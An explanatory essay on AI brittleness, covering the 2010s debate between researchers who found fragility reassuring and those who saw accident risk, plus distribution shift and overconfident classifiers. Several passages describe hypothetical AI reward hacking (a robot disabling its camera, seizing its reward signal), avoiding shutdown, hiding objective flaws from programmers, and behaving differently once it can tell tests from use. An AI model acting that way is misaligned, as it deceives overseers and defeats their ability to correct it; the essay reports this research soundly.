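# Brittle AI as a safety hazard: from reason for calm to source of accidents

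## What did "brittle" mean, and why did it reassure researchers?

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the tendency of a system that performs well under familiar conditions to fail sharply when conditions change slightly. The complaint predates the current generation of AI. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, telling an interviewer that "almost any error will completely paralyze a typical computer program". A person whose brain fails at one attempt finds another way to proceed, he said, because people rarely depend on a single method. Minsky meant conventional programs, which tend to stop when something goes wrong. The systems that now dominate AI usually carry on and produce a wrong answer that looks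 like any other answer.

In the mid-2010s these systems improved quickly, and public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI might one day threaten humanity. Many AI researchers replied that the systems were too fragile to fear. Others saw the same fragility as a hazard in its own right, because a system can be good enough to put to work and still fail without warning. The two groups agreed on most of the facts about how the systems behaved, so this section begins with those facts.

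### How a model learns, and from what

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system gives good results on examples. A simple example is MENACE, a machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built from 304 matchboxes around 1960 to play noughts and crosses. *Machine Learning Explained*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), describes it in detail. Each matchbox stood for one board position and held coloured beads, one colour for each square. To choose a move, an operator found the box for the current position and drew a bead without looking. After a loss, the operator threw away the beads he had drawn during the game. After a draw, he put each one back with an extra bead of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. MENACE played at random at first, and moderately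 well after a couple of hundred games against Michie.

Only the 1,087 bead counts changed. Engineers call such adjustable numbers parameters, and the process of adjusting them training. Training produces a model, which consists of the fixed structure and the adjusted numbers. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI advances of the 2010s, arranges the parameters in many layers and adjusts millions of them, often on tens of millions of examples.

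The training distribution is the population of cases from which the examples come, including how often each kind of case occurs. Brooks simulated MENACE on a computer and trained it against different opponents, keeping the rules and learning procedure the same so that only the training distribution differed. Against a perfect opponent, it learned to avoid losing but not to win, because it never won a game and so never gained the beads that a win adds. Training worked best overall against a strong opponent that made occasional random mistakes, because those games covered a wider range of positions.

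### High scores and sharp failures

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned from some 30 million positions. When Brooks visited DeepMind in June 2017, he asked how the program would have done if the organisers had enlarged the board from 19 by 19 lines to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. He guessed that the human champions would have adapted and still played well. His hosts laughed and told him that even an 18 by 18 board would have wiped the program out. Their remark was an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it came from inside the company that built AlphaGo, and Brooks thought it consistent with what he had seen in MENACE, whose matchboxes contain beads for particular positions and nothing about lines or diagonals in general.

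Capability is what a system can do when it succeeds, and researchers usually measure it by an average score on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Robustness, one part of reliability, is the ability to keep performing when inputs or surroundings differ from those in training. Brittleness is a lack of robustness in a system that otherwise does well.

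Capability and reliability don't always go together. AlphaGo was extremely capable but, if the DeepMind researchers were right, hopeless on a board one line larger or smaller than usual. Brooks also mentioned factory computers still running Windows 3.0, software from 1990, which could do very little but had done one job dependably for more than two decades. A system can also be unreliable when nothing around it changes, if it does a task correctly on one attempt and fails at the identical task on the next.

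Average scores conceal brittleness, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an image classifier errs on 1% of ordinary photographs and on half of the photographs of some kind that was missing from its training, and that one photograph in a thousand is of the missing kind. Its overall error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 1.05%.

Fixing every unfamiliar case would improve the headline figure by about 0.05 of a percentage point. Headline error rates were falling fast in those years. Dietterich reported that Google's speech recogniser got 23% of words wrong in 2013 and 8% in 2015. On a standard image-recognition test with a thousand categories of object, the best system's first five guesses all missed for 28.2% of images in 2010 and 6.7% in 2014. In the same address, he said that vision systems sometimes make "errors that no human would make" and that the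 technology was not yet robust enough for uses where lives were at stake.

Why not train on the missing cases too? Dietterich gave two reasons why that cannot be a complete answer. One is an old puzzle in AI, the qualification problem: nobody can list every condition that an action depends on. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, and it also needs there to be no potato in the tail pipe. The other is a rule of thumb from the theory of learning:

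error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ training data size.

A model of every aspect of the world would be enormously complex, and fitting it would take an impossible amount of data. He concluded that every AI system will therefore have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. That makes brittleness look more like a lasting property of the technology, which can be reduced gradually, than a bug that can be fixed.

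### The reassuring argument

With that background, the case for calm is easy to state.

1. Present systems are narrow. Each does one kind of task, and it breaks when conditions depart from those it was trained for.
2. A machine that threatened humanity would need general and flexible competence, enough to cope with an unfamiliar world and with people trying to stop it.
3. So the successes of present systems are no evidence that such a machine is near.

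This argument is a composite. The researchers who made versions of it relied on different parts, and some of their reasons had little to do with brittleness.

Brooks had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he told readers to relax. He argued that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them, all of which would most likely take centuries. His example was the Roomba, which he thought was perhaps the most purposeful robot then in existence, yet which does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. The Roomba is narrow, but by his own description it is hardly brittle, since it copes with rearranged furniture and has triply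 redundant methods for detecting stairs. His 2014 argument therefore rested on narrowness rather than brittleness.

Brittleness entered the argument a year later, through a distinction between performance and competence. When a person does something well, we infer a wider ability, usually correctly. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that this inference fails for machines. A program of the time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it had no grasp of how the parts of a baby fit together, so a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it into giving the same label. He wrote that fearing runaway AI because of such performances was like seeing a more efficient petrol engine and expecting warp drives. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, made the same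 point with a program that labels a picture "people playing Frisbee in a park" but cannot answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He also called machine learning "very brittle", though he meant mainly that engineers had to prepare data and write special code for every new problem. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was still applying the distinction between performance and competence to predictions about AI.

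Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made a different argument. In a passage preserved in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he objected that the dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting an AI to pursue purposes of its own to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. This argument does not depend on AI being brittle, since calculators are highly dependable.

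Etzioni's October 2016 interview in Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, is closer to the composite. He described existing systems as "narrow savants". His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass a standard eighth-grade science test, and more than 780 teams had worked on it for months. None scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. The best programs chose the iron bat over the plastic spoon as a conductor of electricity largely because the words "iron" and "electricity" appear together in documents, which Etzioni compared to a child's educated guess. He had also asked the AAAI's fellows, a body of senior researchers, when a computer would be as broadly intelligent as people. By his account, nobody expected it within ten years, 67% put it 25 years away or more, and a quarter answered "never".

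Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) made the most careful version of the case in *AI Dangers*, where they appealed to standards of evidence. They first denied that AI was advancing exponentially, as computing hardware had, and said its progress came in irregular spurts. Almost all the recent advances, they pointed out, were in narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data, and none involved a system that improved itself in a loop. They then considered a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips commandeers every resource, humans included, to make more. They granted that the story is not contradictory, but wrote that much of the argument for such risks rests on "mere logical possibility", which a great many threats share. To respond sensibly to a threat, people need an estimate of its likelihood and an understanding of the underlying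 science. Both exist for climate change and gene editing, but Dubhashi and Lappin thought neither did for superintelligence. They judged the probability "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future, and attributed the same view to most leading AI researchers without citing a survey.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is good within its scope. Winning at Go was weak evidence that a general, flexible machine was close, and anyone who treated it as strong evidence was making the mistake Brooks described.

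The argument is much weaker as a forecast. Systems were narrow in 2016, but that didn't show when they would stop being narrow. (Whether broader systems are also less brittle is a separate question.) Brooks half conceded this. He recalled that many researchers had been sure, wrongly, that backpropagation, the learning method underneath deep learning, had no future. In the article that put malevolent AI centuries away, he also cited a review of 95 past predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. He took it to show that everyone guesses, which would make "centuries" a guess too.

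The argument also leaves out harm from systems already in use. A system may need general competence to outwit humanity, but it can misread a road or a medical scan without it. The claim that systems break outside familiar conditions is a reason to worry about such errors. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, noted that an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

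None of the reassurers denied this. Dubhashi and Lappin, who thought the real threat from AI was mass unemployment, approved of recent work that tied safety concerns to actual machine learning. In another 2017 essay, *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks explained why brittleness had so far done little damage. He wrote that AI "has gotten a pass" on reliability because a person usually stands between the system and the consequences and fills in what is missing. A search engine can return several results and leave the user to pick the right one. A robot or a self-driving car gets no such help from the natural world. Brooks took comfort from the slow pace of deployment, since he saw no path to large-scale use three decades after a self-driving vehicle was first demonstrated on a public road. Slow deployment is a reason for calm only while it lasts, and it has no bearing on how a brittle car would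 behave on the road.

Etzioni dismissed the idea of a hundred self-driving cars conspiring to take the White House, but in the same interview he said that he would be "pretty uncomfortable" with a car that had no steering wheel or brake pedal, because of what he knew about computer vision. He preferred a car that could brake for a driver who had fallen asleep.

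## Who turned brittleness into a safety concern, and what did they argue?

Etzioni mentioned in passing his unease about a car without a steering wheel. By then, other researchers had argued for nearly two years that such concerns deserved a research programme. They worried about the fragility that reassured others, because companies and governments were preparing to use the same systems in cars, operating theatres, power grids and weapons.

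### A guarantee with a weak point

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter about the benefits and pitfalls of AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, gave examples of the research the letter called for. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Dietterich and Horvitz commented on the draft. More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the time the paper's later version was published (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Some critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the three rejected. Their stated aim was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

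For the near term, they divided robustness into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not also do things nobody wants. Security means protecting the system from deliberate manipulation, and control means ensuring that people can step in once it is running.

A proof about an AI system, they explained, has this form:

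if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

Here φ stands for assumptions about the surroundings and ψ for requirements on what the system does. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery robot will never hit anyone, provided that nobody on the pavement moves faster than a running adult. If a cyclist uses the pavement, φ is false and the proof no longer applies, so the safety guarantee is brittle. The system can also behave badly while φ holds, if ψ is the wrong requirement. In an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again.

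Ordinary software is easier to verify because its correctness depends on a computer whose workings the programmer knows. The designers of a robot or a car know its surroundings only in part, so they cannot check φ in advance. Learning adds to the difficulty, because the mathematical guarantees that existed for learned systems mostly assumed that every example came independently from the same unchanging source, and even then they required impractically large amounts of data.

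Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, worked on the same gap. In June 2015 he published an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) records the main points he made to the staff of a grant-making organisation two months later. Computer scientists call a formal statement of what a program must do a contract. Steinhardt said that researchers could verify only narrow, low-level contracts, such as that a number stays within a range, and lacked the mathematics to state complicated contracts about the real world. He added that attackers could already get round the simple ones through side channels, which are clues that the formal description leaves out, such as how long a calculation takes. He expected the problem to grow as systems became more complicated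 and interacted more with the world, because it would become harder to specify what matters.

Steinhardt was talking mainly about security, but his reasoning also applies to accidents, because a proof covers only what somebody thought to write down, whether or not an attacker is looking for the omission. He later made a broader version of the claim in *Complex systems are hard to control*, arguing that straightforward attempts to control such systems lead to unintended consequences.

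Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also applied their four headings to systems that might one day exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Without claiming that such systems were near, they argued that few researchers would confidently call their probability negligible, and that this was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure a house that will probably not burn down. To warn against overconfidence, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

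The Rutherford story is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember the famous dismissals that turned out wrong and tend to forget the ones that turned out right. It is a reason to be unsure, and so to doubt Dubhashi and Lappin's "exceedingly small", but it is not the estimate of likelihood they asked for. The near-term half of the agenda did not need such an estimate, because cars with automated driving and share-trading programs already existed.

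### Ordinary mistakes in high-stakes places

Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, made the near-term case most bluntly. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety, and Dietterich welcomed both the money and the attention as overdue. But he regarded the usual fear, of self-aware machines that try to exterminate humanity, as more science fiction than fact. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, a release from Dietterich's university, quoted him as saying that "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". Computers can beat people at chess, he said, but they can still make a wrong move. He wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe even when their AI components make errors.

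Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, had written about the subject that January in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In October, their *Rise of Concerns About AI* gave a fuller list, with five classes of near-term risk. Under bugs, they included the difficulty of making a learned system behave properly when it receives surprising or confusing inputs. They suggested a separate monitoring process that would check the system's actions against its designers' intentions and intervene or raise an alarm. Under cyberattacks, they warned that an adversary could tamper with training data. They named another class after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom obeys him too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might set off at 125 miles per hour. The other two classes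 were shared autonomy, in which control passes awkwardly between machines and people, and the effects of automation on jobs and inequality.

Their remark that a dangerous system need not be very intelligent comes from a separate passage about larger harms. They imagined giving a computer system access to devices that synthesise biologically active molecules, to large parts of the financial markets or to major weapons systems, without careful human oversight. In each case the possible harm depends on what people have connected to the system, so a mediocre program that controls weapons can do more damage than a brilliant one that plays Go.

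Dietterich made the fullest version of the argument in his presidential address, given in 2016 and published in 2017. He observed that personal assistants, advertising and recommendation engines operate where errors do little harm. He listed five emerging uses where errors could kill people or cause financial or infrastructural disaster: self-driving cars, robotic surgery, automated trading, control of the electricity grid and autonomous weapons. The speed that gives automated trading its advantage also prevents people from checking each transaction, and such trading had already magnified swings in the market.

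Dietterich distinguished known unknowns, which are uncertainties that a system's model represents and the system can therefore reason about, from unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out. For example, a hypothetical driving program might assign a probability to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, which is a known unknown. If its model has no way to represent a mattress sliding off a lorry, it cannot assign that event a probability. Dietterich thought that AI had spent decades learning to handle known unknowns and had entered a period in which unknown unknowns were the main problem.

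He also blamed the way engineers formulate problems. They usually write down an objective, a formula that scores each possible outcome, and have the computer find the outcome with the highest score. That outcome often lies at the extreme edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Evolution, he said, instead favours organisms that survive a complicated and uncertain environment, and it maintains diverse populations, so a single threat rarely kills every member. A fleet of machines with identical software lacks this diversity. Dietterich cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's worry that a flaw copied across an entire robot force could be devastating. Dietterich thought that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons without strong guarantees about the robots and their human operators together.

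### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues published the best-known statement of the concern, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in June 2016. The group, which included Steinhardt, came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and credited informal writing by two of its members as an inspiration.

Dario Amodei came to AI safety through brittle software. In an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he recalled speech recognisers that performed almost as well as people on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but terribly on accented speech or noisy recordings. At Google he saw the company's photo software label people of colour as gorillas. He attributed this partly to the classifier and partly to training data that consisted largely of white faces. The software had no information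 about why that error was worse than others. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by taking actions and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers use it for robots and other machinery, where mistakes have physical effects.

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people deploy a badly designed AI system. The definition excludes deliberate attacks and misuse, which they listed as related subjects, and harms such as unemployment, which a system can cause while working exactly as intended. Under this definition, an accident starts with a gap between what a designer intended and what the system does, regardless of the machine's intelligence or motives.

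They classified accidents by the point at which that gap opens, and illustrated each type with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because the route is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switch off its camera so that it detects no mess |
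| Scalable oversight | The designers know what they want but cannot check often enough | Throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, including dangerous ones | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those of its training | Use harsh factory-floor methods in an office |

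The vase example shows why they expected case-by-case fixes to be insufficient. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but a building contains many other things that a robot might damage. If the designer instead subtracts points for every change to the room, the robot has a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room. A better penalty would count only the changes that the robot causes, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

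Of the five problems, distributional shift is the closest to brittleness in the strict sense. Amodei and colleagues wrote that most machine learning systems have an "extremely brittle implicit contract". They are sure to perform well only if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data, which is hard to check and rarely true. They wanted a system that does well on unfamiliar data and also detects when it is doing badly, because otherwise it makes errors with high confidence and no warning. Side effects and reward hacking can occur even in familiar conditions, because a faulty objective leads to harm even after perfect learning from unlimited data. *Concrete Problems* therefore extended the concern from robustness to reliability in general.

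Amodei and colleagues thought that trends in AI could amplify these problems, although the problems can exist without them. Reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, and it ties a system closely to its surroundings because each action affects what the system encounters next. Agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to complete a task, were becoming more complex, as were their environments. A complex environment contains more things to damage, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested that this could explain why researchers had studied such problems so little.

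The remaining trend was toward greater autonomy. A system that only makes recommendations can cause relatively little harm, while one that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. Brooks had credited human intermediaries with keeping brittle systems fairly harmless. He saw little sign that people would soon give up that role, but Amodei and his co-authors expected them to.

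### The argument as premises

These researchers put the emphasis in different places, but most of what they wrote fits a single argument.

1. Learned systems work well in conditions like those of their training, and can fail outside them, often with no warning.
2. Designers cannot foresee every condition that a system will meet, or write down everything that they want from it.
3. People will nevertheless give such systems more consequential work and check them less.
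4. So accidents will happen, and they will become more serious as the work does, unless reliability improves enough to compensate.

By 2016 there was good support for the engineering claims that systems fail outside their training conditions and that designers cannot foresee everything. Researchers could watch a speech recogniser make errors on an unfamiliar accent, and Dietterich had general reasons to think that no model of the world would ever be complete. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later pointed out that machine learning lacked the mathematical tools that let designers in older branches of engineering validate an aircraft or a car to an extremely low chance of failure.

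An engineer could still object that a system does not need foresight if it can detect that something is unfamiliar and then stop or ask for help. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves wrote that a system must know when to "ask for directions", and Amodei said that the photo software should have reported that it was looking at something new. *Concrete Problems* replied that detection remained an open research problem and that asking for help is not always possible when time is short. A classifier can decline to label a photograph, but a car at motorway speed has to do something in the next second, and stopping abruptly is not always safe. The objection therefore holds for some uses but fails most often in those that worried Dietterich.

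The argument included a forecast that companies and governments would deploy these systems in consequential roles, which was its least certain part in 2016. Most of Dietterich's five high-stakes uses were at an early stage. In the forecast's favour, Russell and colleagues described a cycle in which even small improvements in performance are worth large sums, which attracts investment and brings further improvements. But they also quoted a 1994 prediction, co-written by Etzioni, that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. If that prediction is right, people will refuse to use brittle systems, which limits the harm. Otherwise, they will use them anyway and learn about the failures from accidents. Evidence about the models could not show which would happen, because the models would be equally brittle in either case.

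The argument also needs a comparison between the AI system and what it replaces, which its proponents only touched on. An unreliable system can reduce the total number of accidents if it replaces something worse. Russell and colleagues joked that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Their point was about legal liability, but in their example the cars still cause accidents while making the roads safer. The four premises support the claim that a system will cause accidents. To show that it will make the roads more dangerous, one also has to know how often human drivers crash and how often the machine does under the same conditions.

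The premises imply that a brittle system could cause accidents as large as its connections permit: a wrong diagnosis, a crash, a market disruption, perhaps a blackout. A flaw shared by many copies could multiply these. The argument does not by itself establish a risk of human extinction. Amodei and colleagues called small-scale accidents "a very concrete threat" and wrote that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge, although they considered it prudent to prepare for them.

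### In place of superintelligence, or a first look at it

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the argument. Some concluded that people should worry about accidents instead of superintelligence. Dietterich's comments of March 2015 read this way, as did much of the reception of *Concrete Problems*. Olah (2016) announced the work in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, saying most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei told Baum that journalists had reported it as engineers getting practical, in contrast to stories about killer robots. Etzioni, who had ridiculed the idea of cars conspiring against the White House, was quoted as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought the doubts of people like Etzioni had been largely about vagueness, since nobody had explained how to work on the longer-term problem. Microsoft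 went further in its own account of the article by Dietterich and Horvitz, presenting public fear of AI as one more risk.

Others, including Amodei, saw present failures as early forms of the same problem. He told Baum that the scenarios of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are what happens when the five problems occur in a system more powerful than people. He was glad that someone was thinking about those scenarios, and described his disagreement with the people who worked on them as "more tactical". He wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, so that each experiment would show which part of a supposed problem was real. Conn, who introduced the interview, had noticed something similar at a series of White House symposia that summer. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control,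 transparency and bias, which are long-term issues too.

Both camps relied on much the same observation. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many of the dystopian stories about superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They concluded that misunderstood instructions are an old problem and that engineers should design systems that work out what people mean. Amodei started from much the same resemblance and concluded that work on today's systems would be useful later. Both conclusions also depend on whether solutions that work on weak systems keep working on strong ones.

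Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues took up that question in 2016 in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. They considered their agenda to overlap with *Concrete Problems* and described one of their topics, detecting when the training data leave the right answer open, as the same technical challenge as distributional shift. But they differed in what they would accept as a solution. They considered a safeguard unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system is ignorant of some discoverable fact or unable to think of some strategy. For example, a test of a system's behaviour may be trustworthy only because the system cannot tell the test from ordinary use. Once the system learns to tell them apart, the test is no longer trustworthy, and its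 results may not reveal the change.

The reassuring argument that AI "is too brittle to be dangerous" depends on a safeguard of this kind. It means that people are safe because of something the machine cannot do, and the whole industry was working to remove that inability. Taylor and colleagues did not aim the point at Brooks or Etzioni, but it applies to them as it does to any engineer who relies on a system's weakness. It shows that anyone who relies on brittleness needs to keep checking whether it is still there, but not that the protection will disappear soon or that the next one will be worse.

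Taylor and colleagues added that greater skill can make some failures worse. A program that learns a video game by maximising its score might find glitches that yield points and stop playing the game as its designers intended, and a smarter program finds more glitches. Russell and colleagues similarly expected that very capable systems might manipulate or take over their reward signal.

Greater skill may not make every failure on the list worse. A speech recogniser that learns from many accents will meet fewer unfamiliar ones, so ordinary progress could plausibly shrink the problem that brought Amodei to the subject. The claim that today's accidents are early forms of a larger danger is therefore stronger for faulty objectives than for unfamiliar inputs. When Amodei made the connection to Bostrom, he named side effects and reward hacking in particular before extending it to all five.

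The longer-term worry also included systems with a reason to avoid shutdown or correction, a problem absent from misheard speech and mislabelled photographs. Russell and colleagues noted that a system which selects the best actions for completing a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not finish the task afterwards. Taylor and colleagues made a related point about a system that represents its programmers' beliefs. Such a system would do better by its existing objective if it hid any flaw in that objective, because the programmers would correct a flaw they discovered. Both claims were deductions about hypothetical systems, so a speech recogniser's failure on a Scottish accent is not evidence for or against either.

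Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supported the growth of the AI safety field, later complained that such steps had received too little scrutiny. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he observed that people had often based the case for working on AI's long-term effects on the danger of accidents, and that millions of dollars and many career changes had followed from these arguments.

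## Why do models fail on unfamiliar inputs without noticing?

Speech recognisers like those Amodei had trouble with often report high confidence in words they transcribe wrongly. An engineer can make the confidence scores more accurate without improving the transcription. A recogniser that still makes errors on noisy recordings but flags the ones it cannot handle does far less harm, because a person can listen to them.

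### Training on one distribution, working on another

*Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, states the problem formally. A model learns from a probability distribution p₀, and people then use it on a distribution p*. Each distribution covers pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a recording, and y is the right answer, such as the words spoken. Engineers usually have many labelled examples (inputs with their right answers) from p₀ but few or none from p*, because people mostly use a model when they don't already know the answer. Amodei and colleagues asked for good results on p* and a warning when those results are bad.

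Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution p₀ and the test distribution p*. Strange inputs can cause it, but so can a change in the mix of ordinary ones.

| Kind of input | Share of training data | Share in use | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 60% | 1% |
| Rare | 1% | 40% | 30% |

Its average error is then:

on p₀: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%

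on p*: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30% = 12.6%

The model is exactly as good at each kind of input as it was before, and it makes almost ten times as many errors.

Engineers can sometimes see this coming through a technique called importance weighting. They give each example from p₀ a weight

w(x) = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x),

which is how much more often that input turns up in use than in training. The error on p* is a sum, over all inputs, of p*(x) times the chance of an error on x. Since p*(x) equals p₀(x) × w(x), the same sum is a weighted average over the examples the engineers already have. Here a rare input gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.01 = 40 and a common one gets 0.60 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.61. The weighted error comes to 12.6%, as it should. The weights depend only on how often each input occurs, so nobody needs to label anything from p*. Engineers can also use them during training, which pushes the model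 to get the rare inputs right.

The weighted estimate then depends heavily on very few cases. Of 1,000 test examples from p₀, about ten will be rare inputs. Each error on one of them adds four percentage points to the estimate, while an error on a common input adds 0.06 of a point. If the model gets three of the ten wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate on rare inputs runs from about 7% to about 65%, so its overall error in use could be anywhere from 3% to 27%. The 1,000 weighted examples are equivalent to only about 61 unweighted ones, according to a statistical formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. If some kind of input never appears in the training data, p₀(x) is zero, the weight is infinite and the method can't estimate the model's error on that input.

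Collecting and labelling more rare inputs helps, though only with the kinds that the engineers have thought of.

### The assumption behind the weights

Importance weighting also requires what statisticians call the covariate-shift assumption:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

Under covariate shift, inputs may become more or less frequent, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. An epidemic can violate this assumption. Suppose a program learns to diagnose patients from their symptoms in a month with little flu, and a clinic then uses it during a flu epidemic. A patient with a cough and a fever is now much more likely to have flu than a patient with the same symptoms was before, so the right distribution of answers for those symptoms has changed. Reweighting the old records will not reveal this change.

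Engineers cannot test the assumption while the model is in use, because it is a claim about y and they see only x. Amodei and colleagues thought this especially bad for safety, because a model can pass every check its engineers are able to run and still be wrong, with no sign of it.

Some assumptions about how inputs change are easier to check than others. During an epidemic, flu becomes more common but still produces the same symptoms, so p(x | y), the probability of symptoms x given disease y, stays fixed while p(y) changes. An engineer can partly test this assumption by checking whether the symptoms a clinic sees fit some mixture of the known diseases. If no mixture fits, the assumption is false. But the engineer needs an accurate model of how each disease produces symptoms, and these methods can do very badly when that model is wrong.

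A more modest aim is to estimate how often a model is wrong on p* without correcting it. If two models answer yes-or-no questions and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of questions. An engineer who observes 18% disagreement can work back to the 10% error rate without any labels, provided that the models are right more often than not. But if both models learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, they will hardly ever disagree, and the estimated error rate will be close to zero. Every method of this kind needs some assumption about a quantity that nobody observes, and different assumptions fail in different ways.

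### Why confidence doesn't fall when it should

A silent failure is an error that a system makes with high confidence and without any signal that something is wrong. In the classifiers of the 2010s the confidence usually came from a formula called softmax. The network gives each class a score z, and softmax turns the scores into shares:

confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all the classes).

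The shares add up to 100% across the classes the network knows, so a network that recognises the ten digits must divide all its confidence among them even when it receives a photograph of a dog. Exponentials also grow quickly, so a modest lead in the scores can become near-certainty. If nine of ten classes score 0, a top score of 2 gives 45% confidence and a top score of 5 gives 94%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how misleading a network's confidence can be. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. Its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that it misread.

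They also found that, although a confidence of 91% means little by itself, a network tends to give higher confidence to inputs it classifies correctly than to misclassified or unfamiliar ones. So they proposed a simple detector that flags any input whose top confidence is low compared with other inputs. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives some of their results.

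| Model learned from | Unfamiliar inputs | Detection score (AUROC) | Average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Uniform random noise | 99% | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Online posts on 15 subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 75% | 65% |
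| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

The detector performed worst on blog posts, which Hendrycks and Gimpel described as unusually close to the newspaper text the model was trained on. This weakness matters because a person would spot random noise without help, but inputs that look nearly right are the most likely to enter ordinary use unnoticed.

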